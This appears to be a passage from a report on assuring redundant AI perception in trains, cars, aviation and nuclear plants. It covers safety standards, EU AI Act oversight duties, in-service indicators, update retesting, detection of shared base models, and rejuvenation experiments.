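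Bloomfield and Rushby think diverse AI systems are worth having, as long as the safety argument does not depend on them. Their model is a nuclear power station with three layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it crosses those bounds. Engineers make the strongest claim only for the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it makes disruptive emergency shutdowns rarer.

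In a self-driving car, the main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system, built differently and focused on safety, could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes. If it failed to, the emergency system would still be available as a backup.

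Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures on this basis. A design counts as assured only if it includes a conventionally engineered guard that does not depend on AI. A design in which two different AI perception systems build one shared picture of the surroundings is only "weakly assured". Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively link weak assurance to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, close to the train's 1 in 1,400.

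On the train, the guard would be a rangefinder that can apply the brakes. Multiplying its average failure rate by 1 in 1,400 would repeat the same mistake. Engineers need to know how often it fails on the demands that the versions or the arbiter have already handled wrongly. If most of those demands occur in heavy snow, and the rangefinder also works badly in snow, it will add much less protection than its average failure rate suggests.

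A suitable guard may not exist, which weakens this position. A guard simple enough to verify may brake too often, and hard braking can't prevent every kind of road accident. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each suited to particular surroundings, with a trusted detector to select between them. A train is easier to guard than a car because stopping is usually safe and conventional equipment can identify which stretch of line the train is on. But rangefinders can't detect obstacles round a bend, so there the train must slow down or rely on the weaker argument from diversity.

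### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and each step up cuts the permitted failure rate tenfold. Under its 2010 edition, if a dangerous failure requires design faults in two separate elements, engineers may treat the pair as one level better than either element alone. They must first show that the elements are sufficiently independent, and they may raise the level this way only once. This gives much less credit for redundancy than multiplying the elements' failure probabilities would.

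For random hardware faults, the standard instead has engineers estimate a *beta factor*, the share of a channel's failures that would also affect the other channels, by scoring the design on points such as physical separation and diversity. The factor is usually a few per cent. In the earlier example, two of the train's versions shared a fifth of their failures, so using a typical hardware value for learned models would be unsafe.

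For software, the standard recommends writing diverse programs to different specifications more strongly than writing them to the same one. This fits the experiments with students and coding agents, in which an ambiguous specification led separate programs to fail together. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

Learned models fit this framework poorly. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that developers build learned models by methods very different from those that conventional standards recommend. Developers will therefore need alternative safety arguments. The IET also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

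ISO/IEC TR 5469, the source of the redundant-models option described earlier, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

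Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Two people provide some redundancy, but seeing the same suggested match can sway both in the same direction.

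Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It does not require several versions or define how different they should be, so a provider could install identical copies and still describe the system as redundant.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

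Neither article applies directly to safety components of aircraft or of trains under the EU's railway interoperability rules. Instead, under the Act, lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for each of these sectors.

### What aviation and nuclear regulators have published

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the specifications as a response to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Articles 14 and 15.

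The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2), as reported in Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. A system that has to act before any person can respond does not fit easily into either level.

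Nuclear regulators have so far published principles and research. In a joint paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators set out considerations for developers, which they say represent neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The paper covers subjects including system architecture and human factors (CNSC, 2024).

The British regulator has also commissioned two reports from Adelard, a safety consultancy. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found that the existing safety principles are sound but the guidance beneath them needs to be interpreted for AI. It considers how AI fits the regulator's "two-legged" approach, which combines evidence of excellent development with independent checks of the finished system. Using two independent kinds of evidence protects against a flaw in either one, much as N-version redundancy is meant to protect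 against a fault in any one version.

The second report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component. It considers automatic monitors and human supervisors as ways to handle AI failures, and warns that supervisors may have to diagnose unfamiliar kinds of fault as they emerge.

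### Watching the claims in service

An assurance case describes the system as it was when engineers finished testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *safety performance indicators* to detect when the case's claims stop being true. Each indicator tracks whether a minor claim still holds, chosen because it should fail before a major one does. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, but if cars across the whole fleet often come closer, the design or its assurance case is probably at fault.

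For a system with several versions and an arbiter, two useful indicators are how often the versions disagree and how often the arbiter overrules the majority. Either rate can change for good or bad reasons:

| Change | Harmless or good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| More disagreement | A spell of unusual weather | A failing camera or a faulty update |
| Less disagreement | The versions have improved | The versions have become more alike |
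| More overruling | The arbiter is catching a new mistake that two versions share | The arbiter is new or tired |
| Less overruling | The majority is right more often | The arbiter has begun to follow the majority |

The rates alone can't distinguish between the two columns. Random audits of agreed cases show whether silent failures are becoming more common, and test cases with known answers show whether the arbiter has changed.

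Operators also need to know how much the rates vary by chance. If disputes were independent, the daily count in the earlier system with 600 disputes a day would mostly stay between about 550 and 650, and a week at 500 a day would be a real change. But actual disputes cluster, so it is better to compare snowy days with other snowy days and to examine each camera and route separately.

Finding and repairing faults improves safety over the long run. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which this holds, under plausible assumptions, even if the fleet keeps running after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

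### Retesting after updates

When a supplier updates one of three versions, the old joint-failure results no longer apply to the two pairs that include it or to the group as a whole. This is true even if the new version is more accurate, because the update may have removed only the mistakes that the other two versions could outvote and left the ones they share.

Engineers can rerun the versions on stored demands with little effort, but the stored set becomes a less useful test over time because developers who see the results will start to fix those particular cases. Part of the set should therefore stay hidden from them, and the railway should keep adding new cases. A new version can run alongside the old ones for a few weeks, with its outputs recorded but not used. Replacing one version at a time prevents a single bad release from affecting all three.

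Repairs can make the versions more alike. After a near miss with a fallen branch, the natural response is to send the video to all three suppliers. Each version should then handle fallen branches better, but if the suppliers train on the same labelled clips, their versions will also share any mistakes in the labels. Having each supplier label the raw video separately would reduce that risk.

A version that keeps learning in service would need this retesting continuously. Adelard notes that assuring such a version would mean covering every possible change in its behaviour, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The versions should therefore stay fixed between updates.

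### Noticing when suppliers share a base model

Two suppliers can start with separate models and later adapt the same base model to save money. Their product names and interfaces may stay the same, so the railway might never find out. A contract can require suppliers to declare their base models, training data and labelling tools, and to give notice before changing any of them. The IET recommends configuration control, the formal tracking of every part of a system and its changes, and says it should cover data, third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools. A railway could keep one such record for all its suppliers and check it for components that more than one of them uses.

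Declarations may be incomplete, so the railway should also test for shared ancestry. It can keep a fixed set of difficult images and record each version's full output, including the probabilities it gives to wrong labels. If two versions begin to make the same unusual mistakes after an update, the railway should investigate. Such overlap can be easy to see, as in the almost identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models described earlier.

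Conventional parts of the system can become more alike too. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. If the suppliers of the voter and the rangefinder use the same coding model, they could introduce the same fault into two parts that the safety argument treats as separate.

### Restoring corrupted versions

A version can also change without an update, because a stray particle or an intruder can alter a number in a network's memory. To counter this, *rejuvenation* restarts versions from clean copies on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a driving simulator.

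The set-up resembled the team's earlier simulation, with three sizes of one object detector and a majority vote. This time all three detectors started healthy, and the team corrupted them during the drive. A healthy detector became corrupted after 8 seconds on average. Every 3 seconds the system restarted one detector, which took half a second on average. The team drove eight routes of about 30 seconds, five times each with rejuvenation and five times without.

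No run with rejuvenation had a collision, while 33 of the 40 runs without it did. On one route, Wen and colleagues also varied the time between restarts, with five runs per setting. The car collided in none of the runs with restarts every 3 seconds, one with restarts every 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds. Five runs per setting are too few to choose an interval, but collisions increased with the time between restarts, as one would expect.

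The simulation favoured rejuvenation by giving priority, two-thirds of the time, to detectors that were already corrupted. A real system could do this only if it had some way to recognise them. The result without rejuvenation also depends partly on the default, which was again to keep the same speed and course when the detectors disagreed.

Restarting also takes a detector out of service. Restarts took up half a second of every three, so one detector was missing about a sixth of the time, and the other two then had to agree before the car received any output. The restart mechanism can also disable versions or load the wrong software, so the safety argument needs to cover it too. Wen and colleagues assume that the restart mechanism and the voter never fail, because both are simple enough to run in formally verified software or in hardware.

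The team also modelled rejuvenation for traffic sign recognition. It measured the error rates of three networks, which averaged 6.3% when healthy and 24% after deliberate damage. The team assumed that a healthy network stayed uncorrupted for about 25 minutes on average and that the system restarted one network every five minutes.

| Networks | Reliability without scheduled restarts | Reliability with them |
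|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two networks appear to do better than three because the model counts a disagreement between two as safe. That is reasonable for a train that brakes when its versions disagree, but not for a car that keeps driving. The three-network results are probably too favourable, because their formula contains an extra factor. It gives three healthy networks an error rate of 1.1%, while the formula the paper starts from gives 5.3%.

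Rejuvenation repairs corruption but not learned mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest sometimes loading a different version, which would also make attacks harder. The railway would then have to measure joint failures for every group of versions that might run together. If three versions run at a time from a pool of five, there are ten such groups.
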